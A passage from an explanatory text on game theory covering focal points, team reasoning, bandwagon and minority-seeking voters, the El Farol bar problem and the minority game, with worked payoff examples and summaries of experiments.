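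### "What will they do?" and "What should we do?"

One of the two main explanations of how people find a focal point extends the level-k model from the guessing game. Level-0 players choose at random in the guessing game, but in a matching game they choose whatever appeals to them or catches their eye, so their choices follow primary salience. A level-1 player chooses what she thinks most level-0 players will choose. A level-2 player expects this and makes the same choice. Steps of reasoning beyond the first therefore make no difference, as in the guessing game with p = 1.

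The other explanation is *team reasoning*, which the economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", looks for the plan that would be best for the pair if both followed it, and does her own part, without starting from a prediction of what her partner will do. In Bacharach's version, she acts as if an imaginary leader had given them both instructions.

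The two explanations often lead to the same choice. Suppose again that agreeing on photograph A pays each player 2 and agreeing on B pays 1, but that only Ruth and Sam are playing. If Ruth is a level-1 player who thinks Sam will choose at random, A is worth 1 to her on average and B only 0.5, so she chooses A. If she is a team reasoner, she chooses A because both of them choosing A is the best outcome for the pair.

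To tell level-k reasoning from team reasoning, an experimenter needs an option that stands out but that few people would pick for themselves. Suppose Ruth and Sam see four photographs, three of film stars and one of a man in a diving helmet. When people choose freely, 40 percent pick the first star, 35 percent the second, 25 percent the third, and nobody picks the diver. Players at level 1 and above pick the first star. If Ruth is a team reasoner, she sees that "pick the most popular star" is risky because she and Sam may disagree about which star that is, whereas "pick the one that is different" leads them both to the diver.

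Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) used this idea in two experiments in *Explaining Focal Points*. People saw lists of options and either picked one, guessed what others had picked, or tried to match a partner. If people match by level-k reasoning, those trying to match should choose much as the guessers do. If they use team reasoning, they may converge on an option that few people picked and few guessed. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning, while the other supported the cognitive hierarchy model, a relative of level-k in which players expect others to reason at a mixture of lower levels. The researchers also asked players how they had reasoned, and concluded that the way people reason depends on the setting.

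A later study, *Focal points revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017), tested team reasoning against a simpler explanation, that players with no idea what their partner will do might treat all the partner's choices as equally likely and choose whatever is best on that assumption. Players could lose money by failing to match, and the size of the loss depended on what they had chosen. In a made-up example, Ruth and Sam choose among four photographs, one of a diver and three of stars, and a match on any of them pays 10 each. A player who fails to match loses 5 after choosing the diver and nothing after choosing a star. If Ruth thinks Sam will choose at random, a star is worth 2.50 to her on average, while the diver is worth 2.50 minus 3.75, a loss of 1.25, so she should avoid the diver. If she reasons as part of a team, she picks the diver, because neither player loses anything if both choose it.

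Bardsley and Ule also had people play against partners whose behaviour followed one theory or the other, and compared the choices people made with those in the ordinary game. Team reasoning was the most common pattern. When matching was harder, some people seemed to choose as if their partner were picking at random, but the effect was small.

The evidence favours team reasoning, though not overwhelmingly, in games where the players' interests are identical. Level-k has the advantage of using the same kind of player for these games and the guessing game. But if researchers can decide after seeing the results what unthinking, level-0 players find salient, the model can fit almost any result. The picking task reduces this problem by measuring level-0 choices separately.

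Team reasoning is incomplete too. A pair can answer "What should we do?" only if they can see which rule to use, and there are at least three for Schelling's list of numbers: choose the first number, the round one or the unlucky one. The theory also does not specify when people think of themselves as a team, which matters as soon as the players want slightly different things.

### When one player would rather match somewhere else

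Schelling thought that focal points would still work when interests conflicted a little, because someone who will get nothing without a match has to accept the match that is available. In his words, "beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal". He called such situations *tacit bargaining* because the players settle, without talking, who gets more. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) point out that the simplest examples of tacit bargaining have the structure of *Battle of the Sexes*, a standard game in which two people want to end up together but disagree about where.

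In one of his survey questions with this structure, player A got $3 and player B got $2 if both chose heads, and the amounts were reversed if both chose tails. Sixteen of the 22 people in A's position chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 in B's position, although heads paid B less. In another, three players held the letters A, B and C. Each wrote the letters in some order, and if all three orders agreed, the player whose letter came first got $3, the next $2 and the last $1. Nine of 12 A's, 10 of 12 B's and 14 of 16 C's wrote ABC.

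Schelling took these answers as support, and the results for the letters do support him. Three people answering this way would all write ABC more than half the time, whereas three people choosing orders at random would all agree once in 36 tries on average. The coin results are weaker evidence, since the chance of a match was 58 percent, compared with 76 percent when heads and tails paid the same and 50 percent for people who choose at random.

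Nearly fifty years later, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested the question systematically in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*. One of their games, described in their web appendix, asked people to imagine being paired with a University of Chicago student, with each player choosing to go to either the Sears Tower or the AT&T Building. When a match at either place paid both players $100, 90 percent chose the much more famous Sears Tower, which gives two people an 82 percent chance of meeting. In another version, a match at one building paid one player $101 and the other $100, and a match at the other building reversed this. Only about 60 percent of people in each position then chose the Sears Tower, and the chance of meeting fell to 52 percent, barely above the 50 percent that random choice would give.

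In further games the options were simply labelled X and Y. The first player always did better if they matched on Y, and the second player if they matched on X, but the size of the difference varied.

| Pay for matching on X (first, second player) | Pay for matching on Y (first, second player) | First players choosing X | Second players choosing X | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
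| $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

In all three unequal games, people matched less often than they would have by tossing coins. When the payoffs differed by 10 cents, most players in both positions chose the option that was better for the other player, so they often failed to match. When the payoffs differed by $1 or $5, most players chose the option that was better for themselves, which also led to mismatches.

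Greed alone would explain the failures to match only at the larger payoff differences, and politeness only at the smallest. Crawford and colleagues suggested that level-k reasoning could account for both. Suppose that level-0 players choose the option that pays them more 52 percent of the time. A level-1 first player then expects her partner to choose X with probability 0.52. In the 10-cent game, X is worth 0.52 × $5 = $2.60 to her and Y is worth 0.48 × $5.10 = $2.45, so she chooses X, the option her partner prefers. In the $1 game, X is still worth $2.60, but Y is worth 0.48 × $6 = $2.88, so she chooses Y. The second player reasons in the same way about the opposite options, so the two fail to match in both games.

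This explanation works only if level-0 players choose the option that pays them more between 50.5 and 54.5 percent of the time. Below that range, level-1 players would hold out even in the 10-cent game, and above it they would give way even in the $1 game. The general idea has wider support. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2010), in *Strategic Thinking*, review experiments on many kinds of game and find that people facing a new game usually start from an instinctive reaction and adjust it by one to three best responses.

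The unequal payments should not have affected a pure team reasoner's choice. Matching on X and matching on Y gave the pair the same total, so the pair had no reason to prefer either, and the label should have decided the choice as it did when the payments were equal. Perhaps people stop asking "What should we do?" when they see that one of them will do better than the other. If so, how people reason depends partly on the payments, and the good results for team reasoning in games of pure matching will not carry over to games with some conflict.

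The skyscraper game is an example of mixed goals. Each player gets $100 for matching, plus $1 if they match at one particular building. One would expect the $100 to easily outweigh the $1. If Ruth gets the extra dollar at the AT&T Building and believes there is a 90 percent chance that Sam will go to the Sears Tower, her expected payoff is $90 at the Sears Tower and $10.10 at the AT&T Building. The dollar could change her choice only if she thought Sam was almost equally likely to choose either building.

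So the dollar must reduce matching by changing what the players expect. When the payments are equal, the fame of the Sears Tower is the only thing to notice. When they are unequal, each player also notices the money, knows that the other has noticed it, and can no longer be sure whether the other will act on the money or the fame. Once that doubt leaves Ruth thinking Sam is about 50 percent likely to choose the tower, a dollar is enough to decide her choice. A preference that Ruth kept to herself should reduce matching much less, because Sam would have no reason to doubt that she was going to the tower.

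Whether a second goal helps or hurts also depends on whether the players share it. When Ruth and Sam each got 2 for matching on A and 1 for matching on B, both had a reason to choose A, and each could count on the other to see it. In the skyscraper game, the difference in pay gave them reasons to choose different buildings. People who want to agree can therefore find it easier when they all care a little about where they end up, provided they prefer the same place.

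## How does wanting to back the winner differ from wanting a candidate to win?

In the matching games so far, the players cared mainly about agreeing. Voters in an election usually care about the result, but some may also like to have voted for the winner. A vote for A could come from someone who wants A to win or from someone who wants to back the winner, and these two voters react differently to what they expect other people to do.

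Ruth, Sam and Tess are now the judges of a contest. Each votes for A or B, and the majority decides. Hedges and colleagues keep this rule and change what the judges want. In one version, all three have outcome goals. Ruth and Sam want A to win, and Tess wants B to win. In another, Ruth still wants A to win, but Sam and Tess are *Keynesian players*, who have no preference between A and B and only want to have voted for the winner. In the last version, all three are Keynesian players, as they were in the small version of Keynes's competition.

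A judge's payoff is 1 if she gets what she wants and 0 if she doesn't. The table lists payoffs in the order Ruth, Sam, Tess. The names in brackets are the judges who would gain by switching alone, so a cell without a name is an equilibrium.

| Profile | Result | Ruth and Sam want A, Tess wants B | Ruth wants A, Sam and Tess are Keynesian | All three are Keynesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | A | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
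| AAB | A | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 (Tess) | 1, 1, 0 (Tess) |
| ABA | A | 1, 1, 0 (Tess) | 1, 0, 1 (Sam) | 1, 0, 1 (Sam) |
| BAA | A | 1, 1, 0 (Tess) | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 (Ruth) |
| ABB | B | 0, 0, 1 (Sam) | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 (Ruth) |
| BAB | B | 0, 0, 1 (Ruth) | 0, 0, 1 (Ruth, Sam) | 1, 0, 1 (Sam) |
| BBA | B | 0, 0, 1 (Ruth, Sam) | 0, 1, 0 (Ruth, Tess) | 1, 1, 0 (Tess) |
| BBB | B | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

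When all three judges have outcome goals, the payoffs depend only on who wins. They are 1, 1, 0 if A wins and 0, 0, 1 if B wins, and the equilibria are AAA, AAB and BBB. With two Keynesian judges, the equilibria are AAA, BAA, ABB and BBB. With three, they are only AAA and BBB.

AAB is an equilibrium when Tess wants B to win, but not when she is a Keynesian player. In both cases, A wins by two votes to one and Tess gets 0. If she wants B to win, she gets 0 because A won, and she can't change that, since A has two votes without hers. If she is a Keynesian player, she gets 0 because she voted for the loser, and she can get 1 by switching to A.

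### When a vote matters

A judge is pivotal when the other two split. A judge who wants a particular candidate to win has reason to care how she votes only when she is pivotal, because otherwise her vote doesn't change the result. A Keynesian player, who wants to vote for the winner, has reason to care only when the other two agree, because that is the only time she can back the loser.

When Ruth wants A and the others are Keynesian players, Sam and Tess vote the same way in every equilibrium. Ruth is therefore never pivotal, as Hedges and colleagues point out, and she can vote either way. She votes against her own favourite both in BAA, where A wins anyway, and in BBB, where A would lose whatever she did. She has no reason to vote for B in these profiles, but they are equilibria because she gains nothing by switching.

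B wins in ABB and BBB even though nobody prefers it. Ruth prefers A, and Sam and Tess don't mind which candidate wins. If everyone voted for A, Ruth would get 1 instead of 0 and the others would lose nothing. But Ruth cannot change the result alone, and Sam and Tess have no reason to switch because they already get 1 each.

These equilibria are fragile if the judges know one another's goals. Voting for A is weakly dominant for Ruth, since it never hurts her and it helps her if the others split. If Sam is sure that she will vote for A, he can guarantee that he backs the winner by doing the same, because A then has two of the three votes. Voting for B works only if Tess also votes for B. Tess can reason in the same way, so all three vote for A. One judge who cares which candidate wins can therefore decide the result when the other two only want to back the winner. With five judges, one such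 person is not enough, because the other three might all vote for B. But A is still the better choice for Sam if he thinks those three will vote at random, since he has a 7 in 8 chance of backing the winner with A and a 1 in 2 chance with B.

The profile BBB is an equilibrium in every version, but whether players stick to it when they are slightly unsure of each other's votes depends on their goals. Suppose Ruth thinks that each of the others has a 10 percent chance of voting for A. If she votes for A, it wins with probability 0.19, since she needs at least one of the others to join her. If she votes for B, A wins with probability 0.01 and B with probability 0.99. If she wants A to win, she compares 0.19 with 0.01 and votes for A. If she is a Keynesian player, she compares 0.19 with 0.99 and votes for B. She would keep voting for B as long as she thought each of the others less than 50 percent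 likely to vote for A. A group of Keynesian players can therefore stay with an option they don't like even when they have considerable doubt about each other's votes, while a judge who wants A to win should vote for it as soon as she thinks the others might split.

### Winner, majority, most matches or average

Sam's goal in this game is to vote for the winner. He could also want to be in the majority, to match as many people as possible, or, if A counts as 0 and B as 1, to be near the average. For all four goals, his best choice is to vote as most of the others do. With more than two options, his best choice can depend on which goal he has.

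Suppose a club of 101 members is choosing an annual fee of £20, £40 or £60. The two fees with the most votes go to a second round. Tess expects 40 of the other 100 members to vote for £20, 25 for £40 and 35 for £60. In the second round, 20 of the 25 who chose £40 would switch to £60 and the other five to £20, so £60 would win by 55 votes to 45, not counting Tess's vote.

| What Tess wants from her first-round vote | Her best vote | Reason |
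|---|---|---|
| To vote for the eventual winner | £60 | It wins the second round |
| To match as many members as possible | £20 | Forty others vote for it |
| To be near the average | £40 | The average vote is £39 |
| To be in a majority | none | No fee gets more than half the votes |

Even with two options, backing the winner is the same as voting with the majority only under simple majority rule. If a proposal to raise a fee needs two-thirds of the votes and gets 60 percent, it fails, and the 40 percent who voted against it are on the winning side but in the minority.

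Outcome goals are also more complicated when there are more than two options. With two candidates, someone who wants a particular result should vote for her favourite, but with three she may do better to vote for someone else, as *On the Theory of Strategic Voting* (Myatt, 2007) discusses. In the 1970 election for a US senator from New York, the conservative James Buckley won with about 39 percent of the vote, while two candidates to his left got about 37 and 24 percent. A liberal who preferred the third-placed candidate had a good reason to vote for the second-placed one to keep Buckley out. An observer might think she had switched to join the winning side, although she cared only about the result.

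Myatt's model suggests one way to tell strategic voters from Keynesian players. In his model, a voter has less reason to vote strategically when more of the others do, whereas a Keynesian player has more reason to switch to a candidate when others do.

### Models of voters who like to win

Few real voters are likely to be pure Keynesian players, so economists usually study people who want their favourite to win and also want to have voted for the winner. In a simple model, a voter's expected payoff is the value of the favourite's victory, V, times its probability, plus the value of having backed the winner, *a*, times the probability of having done so.

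In a large election, even a tiny *a*, the value a voter places on having backed the winner, could change someone's vote. Agranov, Goeree and colleagues (2017), in *What Makes Voters Turn Out*, cite an estimate that in elections to the US Congress, about one vote in 100,000 goes to a candidate who ties or wins by a single vote. Suppose Ruth thinks her favourite has a 30 percent chance of winning. If she votes for the rival instead, she raises her chance of having backed the winner by 40 percentage points and gives up at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the election. She should switch if *a* is more than 1/40,000 of V, the value she places on her favourite winning.

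The economist Steven Callander worked out what happens when everyone wants to back the winner in *Bandwagons and Momentum in Sequential Voting* (2007). Unlike Ruth and Tess, his voters all want the better candidate to win, and they disagree only because each has different private information about who that is. They vote one after another, as states do in US presidential primaries. Callander finds an equilibrium in which a *bandwagon* is certain to begin at some point, meaning that people start to vote for the leader whatever their own information suggests. The bandwagon can take much longer to begin than in older models where people only learn from each other, in which one or two favourable choices are enough. Each vote also keeps some chance of deciding the result, even with infinitely many voters, because later voters react to earlier ones.

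Callander then compared voting in turn with everyone voting at once. US primaries have moved closer to voting at once as more states hold theirs early in the season, a trend known as front-loading. In a close race, voting at once makes better use of what the voters know, which counts in favour of front-loading. In a lopsided race, voting in turn does better because of the bandwagons.

In *Majority rule when voters like to win*, Callander (2008) models an election in which everyone votes at once. If voters care only about which candidate wins, there is only one equilibrium in which their votes respond to their information. If they also want to back the winner, there are more such equilibria. Most of these use the voters' information badly, and in some the information helps to elect the worse candidate. A large electorate can still choose the better candidate almost every time if there is no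 front-runner, but if there is one, no equilibrium uses the voters' information effectively.

In *Sequential Voting with Externalities* (2012), Alon, Babaioff and colleagues give each voter a personal favourite instead of assuming that one candidate is better. They describe her goals with four numbers, one for each combination of whether she votes for her favourite and whether that candidate wins. The numbers can represent several kinds of voter, including one who is satisfied only if she votes for her favourite and that candidate wins.

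| | Votes for favourite, who wins (α) | Votes for rival, who wins (γ) | Votes for favourite, who loses (β) | Votes for rival, who loses (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter with an outcome goal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Keynesian player | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fan | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alon and colleagues assume that α is the largest number and γ the next largest. The Keynesian player and the fan are the two extremes that this assumption allows, and it excludes voters who care only about the outcome. The assumption is quite strong, because it means a voter would rather vote for the crowd's choice and see her favourite lose than have her favourite win without her vote.

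In Alon and colleagues' main model, people vote in turn and can see all the earlier votes, as with likes on a social network. On average, half of the voters prefer each option, and an option wins when it leads by some large number of votes. Alon and colleagues prove that everyone starts voting for the leader once it has a small lead, and that the size of this lead does not depend on the winning margin. A larger winning margin therefore doesn't let more people's preferences count.

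The argument works backwards from the end of the contest. Suppose α is 10, γ is 3 and β is 1, and an option wins once it leads by K votes. Ruth's favourite is K − 1 votes behind. If she votes for the leader, it wins and she gets 3. If she votes for her favourite, it is K − 2 votes behind, and it has a 1 in K chance of winning if everyone after her votes for their own favourite. She then expects 10/K + (1 − 1/K), or 1 + 9/K. When K is 5 or more, this is less than 3, so she votes for the leader.

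If a lead of 100 wins, a lead of 99 is therefore enough, which makes 98 enough, and so on down to 4. At K = 4, Ruth expects 3.25 from voting for her favourite, so the reasoning stops there. With these numbers, the contest is effectively over when one side leads by 4, which takes 16 votes on average, whether the official winning margin is a hundred votes or a million.

Alon and colleagues show that hiding earlier votes to prevent copying can make things worse when one option is more popular than the other. In some of their cases, people who can't see earlier votes do best to vote for the popular option whatever they prefer, so their preferences don't affect the result. When people vote in turn and can see earlier votes, the first voter votes sincerely and the others copy her. Suppose three voters each have a 60 percent chance of preferring B. If all three vote for B regardless, the option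 that most of them prefer wins 65 percent of the time. If two of them copy a sincere first voter, it wins 76 percent of the time.

### Do real voters follow the winner?

Agranov and colleagues cite a 2003 survey of 8,907 Brazilians in which 13 percent agreed that they always voted for the probable winner. Survey answers may not match how people vote, so researchers have looked for elections in which some voters knew who was winning and similar voters didn't.

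Until 2005, French territories in the Americas and French Polynesia voted on the same Sunday as mainland France, but several hours later because of the time difference. Television channels announced very accurate estimates of the result when the last mainland polling stations closed, so many people in these territories could vote knowing who had won. A reform then moved their vote to the Saturday before. Morton, Muller and colleagues (*Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, 2015) compared presidential elections before and after the reform. One of their comparison groups was France's eastern territories, which had always voted before the mainland result came out.

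Between 2002 and 2007, turnout rose from 55 to 64 percent in the eastern territories and from 46 to 65 percent in the western ones. Morton and colleagues estimate that knowing the result had reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points. They found no significant change in parliamentary elections, where the mainland result does not decide who represents a territory. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* estimates a smaller fall of 3 to 4 points in the 2017 presidential run-off, when Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls before French polling stations had closed.

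These falls in turnout are what one would expect if people vote to affect the result, since a vote can't change one that is already settled. People who mainly wanted to back the winner would have found that easier once they knew who the winner was.

Morton and colleagues also found signs of a bandwagon among those who did vote. Before the reform, each extra point of the winner's lead on the mainland went with about 1.2 extra points of lead in the western territories. After the reform, it went with about 4 fewer. This evidence is much weaker than the turnout result because the post-reform figure comes from 20 observations covering only two elections. The right-wing Nicolas Sarkozy led on the mainland in 2007, and the left-wing François Hollande led by a smaller margin in 2012. Territories that simply leaned left would produce the same pattern. Morton and colleagues also could not tell whether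 people switched their votes to the leader or whether the leader's supporters were more willing to turn out.

Even a clear bandwagon would not prove that people like to back winners, because they may treat other people's votes as information. In the model in Knight and Schiff's *Momentum and Social Learning in Presidential Primaries*, voters in late states are unsure how good the candidates are and try to work out from early results what earlier voters knew. Knight and Schiff fitted the model to daily polls from the 2004 Democratic primary and estimate that early voters had up to 20 times as much influence as late ones. John Kerry gained support after surprising wins in early states, mostly at the expense of Howard Dean, who had been well ahead. In the model, a candidate gains only by doing better than expected, since voters learn nothing new from an expected win. But a surprising win also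 makes a candidate more likely to win the nomination, so people who like to back winners would also have moved towards Kerry then.

Experimenters can remove this explanation by telling people exactly what each result is worth to them. Agranov and colleagues ran 440 elections with 22 groups of nine people. In each election, a computer chose one of two jars for the group. One held two red balls and one blue, and the other held two blue and one red. Each person drew a ball and got $2 if the group elected that colour. People could vote for either colour at a cost of 25 or 50 cents, or abstain for free. Before voting, they guessed how many votes each colour would get. In some groups people knew only their own colour, in some they also knew which jar the group had, and in some they held a poll first. Because everyone knew which colour paid them, a poll could not change their mind about which was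 better for them.

If people vote only to affect the result, they should vote less when they expect a landslide, whichever side is ahead. But the share who voted depended on which side they expected to win.

| What people knew | Expected their colour to lose by 2 or more votes | Expected a close result | Expected their colour to win by 2 or more votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own colour | 29% | 46% | 52% |
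| Which jar the group had | 26% | 59% | 55% |
| The result of a poll | 22% | 62% | 50% |

The last column covers only the second half of each session. People who expected a heavy defeat tended to stay at home, but people who expected an easy win voted about as often as those who expected a close result.

This helped the larger side. When voting cost 25 cents and people knew which jar they had, the standard theory predicted that 70 percent of the majority and all of the minority would vote, because a minority supporter's vote is more likely to change the result. Actual turnout was 63 percent for the majority and 38 percent for the minority. The jar's more common colour won 91 percent of the time when people knew which jar it was, and 74 percent when they didn't.

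Agranov and colleagues argue that risk aversion, regret or a sense of duty to the majority would not produce this pattern. They then estimated *a* for each person and found that it was zero for more than 30 percent. A model with two types of people, one valuing having backed the winner at 11 cents and the other at 50 cents, accounted for 78 percent of the decisions, almost as many as a model with a separate value for each person.

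The wish to back any winner does not fit these results perfectly, though. Someone who values backing the winner at 50 cents and is sure her colour will lose should pay 25 cents to vote for the other colour, but people voted against their own colour less than 3 percent of the time. The model can accommodate this because people were rarely certain of the result, but most of them look more like fans than Keynesian players. They seem to have enjoyed taking part in a victory they wanted and gained little from joining someone else's. Some may also have been repeating what had just worked, since people who had voted and won in one round were considerably more likely to vote in the next.

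The winner is usually the majority's choice, so someone who votes for the likely winner might be trying to please the majority rather than to be on the winning side. Morton and Ou (2014), in *What Motivates Bandwagon Voting Behavior*, separated these motives by comparing two kinds of election. In one, a majority preferred one option. In the other, the two groups were equal in size, but the voting rule favoured one of them. Someone who votes for the likely winner against their own interest could be acting generously towards the majority in the first kind of election, but not in the second, which has no majority.

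Morton and Ou found this behaviour in the equal elections too, mainly when votes were secret and people knew how earlier elections had gone, which is fairly direct evidence that some people like to back a winner for its own sake. When votes were public, the behaviour disappeared, while voting for the larger group's favourite became much more common. Morton and Ou connect this with other experiments in which people behave more generously when someone is watching. If these voters had backed the winner to impress others, they should have done so more in public, so any pleasure they took in winning seems to have been private.

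## What happens when players want to differ from one another?

Now suppose that Ruth, Sam and Tess are *minority-seekers*, who only want to vote for the loser, whether that is A or B. Hedges and colleagues call a judge like this a "punk". The majority still decides the result, and a judge gets 1 for voting for the losing side and 0 otherwise.

If all three vote for A, they all get 0, and any of them could get 1 by switching to B alone. AAA is therefore not an equilibrium, and neither is BBB. In AAB, Tess gets 1 and has no reason to move. Ruth and Sam get 0, but neither can do better by switching alone. If Ruth switches to B, B wins with two votes, so she is on the winning side again and still gets 0. The same is true of every profile that splits two to one, so six of the eight profiles are equilibria.

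When the judges all wanted to vote for the winner, only AAA and BBB were equilibria. With three judges, each profile is therefore an equilibrium under exactly one of the two goals. With five judges, some profiles are equilibria under neither goal. One example is four votes for A and one for B. A Keynesian player who voted for B would switch to A. If all five are minority-seekers, an A voter would switch to B, because B would still lose with two votes.

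| Judges | Profiles | Equilibria if all want to match the winner | Equilibria if all want to differ from the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 2 (unanimous) | 6 (two to one) |
| 5 | 32 | 2 (unanimous) | 20 (three to two) |
| 7 | 128 | 2 (unanimous) | 70 (four to three) |

*The minority game*, a 2007 review by the economist Willemien Kets, gives the general rule. When 2k + 1 players each want to be in the minority, any split with exactly k of them on one side is an equilibrium. A player on the larger side then neither gains nor loses by switching. Everyone in a group can match at once, but fewer than half can be in the minority.

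### Why differing is harder than matching

There are more equilibria, but players find it harder to reach one. Ruth, Sam and Tess have the same goal and the same information, yet one of them has to vote differently from the other two. If Ruth finds a good argument for voting B, Sam and Tess can find it too, and if all three vote B, they all lose. Kets points out that this need to differ conflicts with a common principle in game theory, that rational players in identical positions choose alike.

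Players who want to differ can't rely on the things that help people match. Everybody thinks of the Sears Tower, which makes it a good place to meet people but a bad place to avoid them. The judges need something that tells them apart, such as an agreement that the youngest votes for B. But the other two would get nothing from that agreement, so they would have no reason to keep it. Precedent has the same weakness, because last week's losers don't want to repeat last week's result.

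Players who want to be in the minority can't settle on a choice by reasoning in steps either. In the two-thirds guessing game, each step lowers the guess towards zero. But in a minority game, if level-0 players lean towards A, level-1 players choose B, level-2 players choose A, and so on without end. A group may still divide quite evenly, but only because its members stop at different steps.

The judges can also leave the choice to chance, which game theorists call a *mixed strategy*. Suppose Sam and Tess each vote for A with probability q. If Ruth votes for A, she is in the minority when both of them vote for B, with probability (1 − q)². If she votes for B, she is in the minority with probability q². These are equal only when q is 1/2. So it is an equilibrium for all three to toss a fair coin, and Kets reports that this is the only equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, however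 large the group.

If the three judges toss coins, they all vote the same way a quarter of the time, and nobody wins. Each judge therefore wins a quarter of the time, compared with a third on average if they always split two to one. The shortfall is smaller in a large group. Among 101 players who toss coins, each has about a 46 percent chance of being in the minority, and the best possible average is 49.5 percent.

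Kets adds that players have little reason to keep tossing a coin. When Sam and Tess toss coins, Ruth does equally well by choosing A, choosing B or tossing a coin. If she can spot a pattern in their choices, she can beat them.

There are stranger equilibria too. In one, Ruth always votes for A and Sam always votes for B. Tess is then in the majority whatever she does, so she can vote however she likes, and her vote decides which of the other two wins.

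If one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, the game has no equilibrium unless they choose at random. In *matching pennies*, Ruth and Sam each put down a coin showing heads or tails. Ruth wins if the coins match, and Sam wins if they differ. If both show heads, Sam wants to switch to tails. Ruth then wants to switch to tails too, Sam wants to go back to heads, and Ruth wants to follow him, so the cycle repeats. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads or tails with equal probability. If Ruth showed heads 60 percent of the time, Sam could win 60 percent of the time by always showing tails. A penalty kick in football is much the same, because the goalkeeper wants to match the kicker's choice of side and the kicker wants to differ.

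### The El Farol bar

The economist Brian Arthur made the problem of differing famous with the example of El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that had Irish music on Thursdays. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) describes a version in which 100 people decide each week whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come. People can't talk to one another beforehand, and they know only how many came in past weeks. Each person goes if she expects fewer than 60 to come and stays home if she expects more.

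Any forecast that everybody shares will be wrong. If all 100 people expect a quiet evening at the bar, they all come, and if they all expect a crowd, nobody comes. Arthur concluded that there is no correct way to forecast attendance, because the best forecast depends on which forecasts other people are using.

He then simulated people who use rules of thumb. Suppose the last five attendances were 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. Someone who expects the same number as last week forecasts 35 and goes. Someone who expects the mirror image of last week around 50 forecasts 65 and stays at home. Someone who looks for a five-week cycle forecasts 76 and also stays at home. Arthur made up several dozen such rules and gave each of the 100 simulated people a random handful, such as 6 or 12. Each person tracked how accurate her rules had been and acted on the most accurate one.

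Average attendance always settled at 60. At any time, about 40 percent of the rules in use forecast more than 60 people and 60 percent forecast fewer, but the rules in each group kept changing. Arthur compared this to a forest that keeps its shape while individual trees come and go. Cycles disappeared quickly, because if people noticed that the bar was full every third week, they stayed away that week.

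Arthur argued that forecasting errors correct themselves. If 70 percent of the rules in use kept forecasting a crowd, only about 30 people would come, so the rules that forecast numbers near 30 would become the most accurate and more people would go. He admitted that it would be hard to make this argument mathematically exact. The argument also depends on people having different sets of rules, because if everybody had the same set, they would all act on the same rule and the bar would be either full or empty.

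Average attendance doesn't show whether the evenings were good, though, since attendance could average 60 by alternating between 20 and 100. If each person went with probability 0.6, attendance would also average 60, but it would be between 50 and 70 in about 95 percent of weeks. A useful test of any way of dividing people between going and staying home is therefore whether it does better than these random choices.

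In *The Costs of Miscoordination*, Kets looks back on Arthur's paper and writes that game theory is badly equipped for this question. It usually assumes that players will reach some equilibrium, and does little to explain how people who all use the same forecast could get there. She argues that if they settle down at all, it will be because they keep behaving differently from one another.

### The minority game

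In 1997 the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned Arthur's problem into the *minority game*. In each round, an odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the smaller side win. Examples in *Minority Games* (2008) include drivers choosing between roads and people choosing between restaurants, all hoping to find the less crowded one. Physicists have mostly used the game as a simple model of a financial market, where selling can be profitable when most people are buying.

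After each round, the players learn which side won, and they remember the last m results. With a memory of two rounds, there are four possible histories: AA, AB, BA and BB. A rule specifies which side to choose after each history, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rules. With a memory of three, there are eight histories and 256 rules. Each player gets a few rules at random, usually two. She gives each of her rules a point whenever it would have picked the winning side, whether or not she used it, and in each round she uses the rule with the most points.

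This way of scoring makes unused rules look better than they are, because it ignores the player's own effect on the result. Suppose Ruth and Sam chose A and Tess won with B. Ruth gives a point to her unused rule that picked B, but if she had followed it, B would have had two votes and lost. Kets reports that this mistake matters even in very large groups. Players who allow for their own effect settle into an equilibrium with the group split almost evenly, while players who ignore it never settle.

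How far the numbers swing depends on the ratio of histories to players. This table covers 301 players with two rules each.

| Rounds remembered | Possible histories | Histories per player | Swings compared with tossing coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.01 | much larger |
| 7 | 128 | 0.43 | smaller |
| 15 | 32,768 | 109 | about the same |

If players remember only the last two rounds, there are just 16 possible rules for 301 people, and many players hold the same ones. When a rule has done well, everyone who holds it starts to use it, and they end up together on the crowded side. With a longer memory, there are enough rules for players to hold different ones. Every rule also has an opposite that picks the other side after every history, and when about as many players use a rule as use its opposite, their choices cancel out. With a very long memory, the rules have so little in common that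 the players act as if they were choosing at random.

The swings are smallest when there is about one history for every three players, which for 301 players means a memory of six or seven rounds. The players then do better than they would by tossing coins, although each tries only to win and they have no way to cooperate.

When the memory is too short, players do better if they sometimes use a rule that doesn't have the most points. If they always switch to the rule with the most points, they overreact together, and a little randomness reduces this.

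### What people do in these games

Economists have run similar experiments with *market-entry games*, in which each player decides whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. Suppose that staying out pays 1 and entering pays 1 plus 2 for each place left over. If there are 8 places and 7 people enter, they get 3 each. If an eighth enters, all eight get 1, the same as for staying out, and a ninth would reduce every entrant's payoff to −1. In equilibrium, 7 or 8 people enter, but the rules don't determine which ones.

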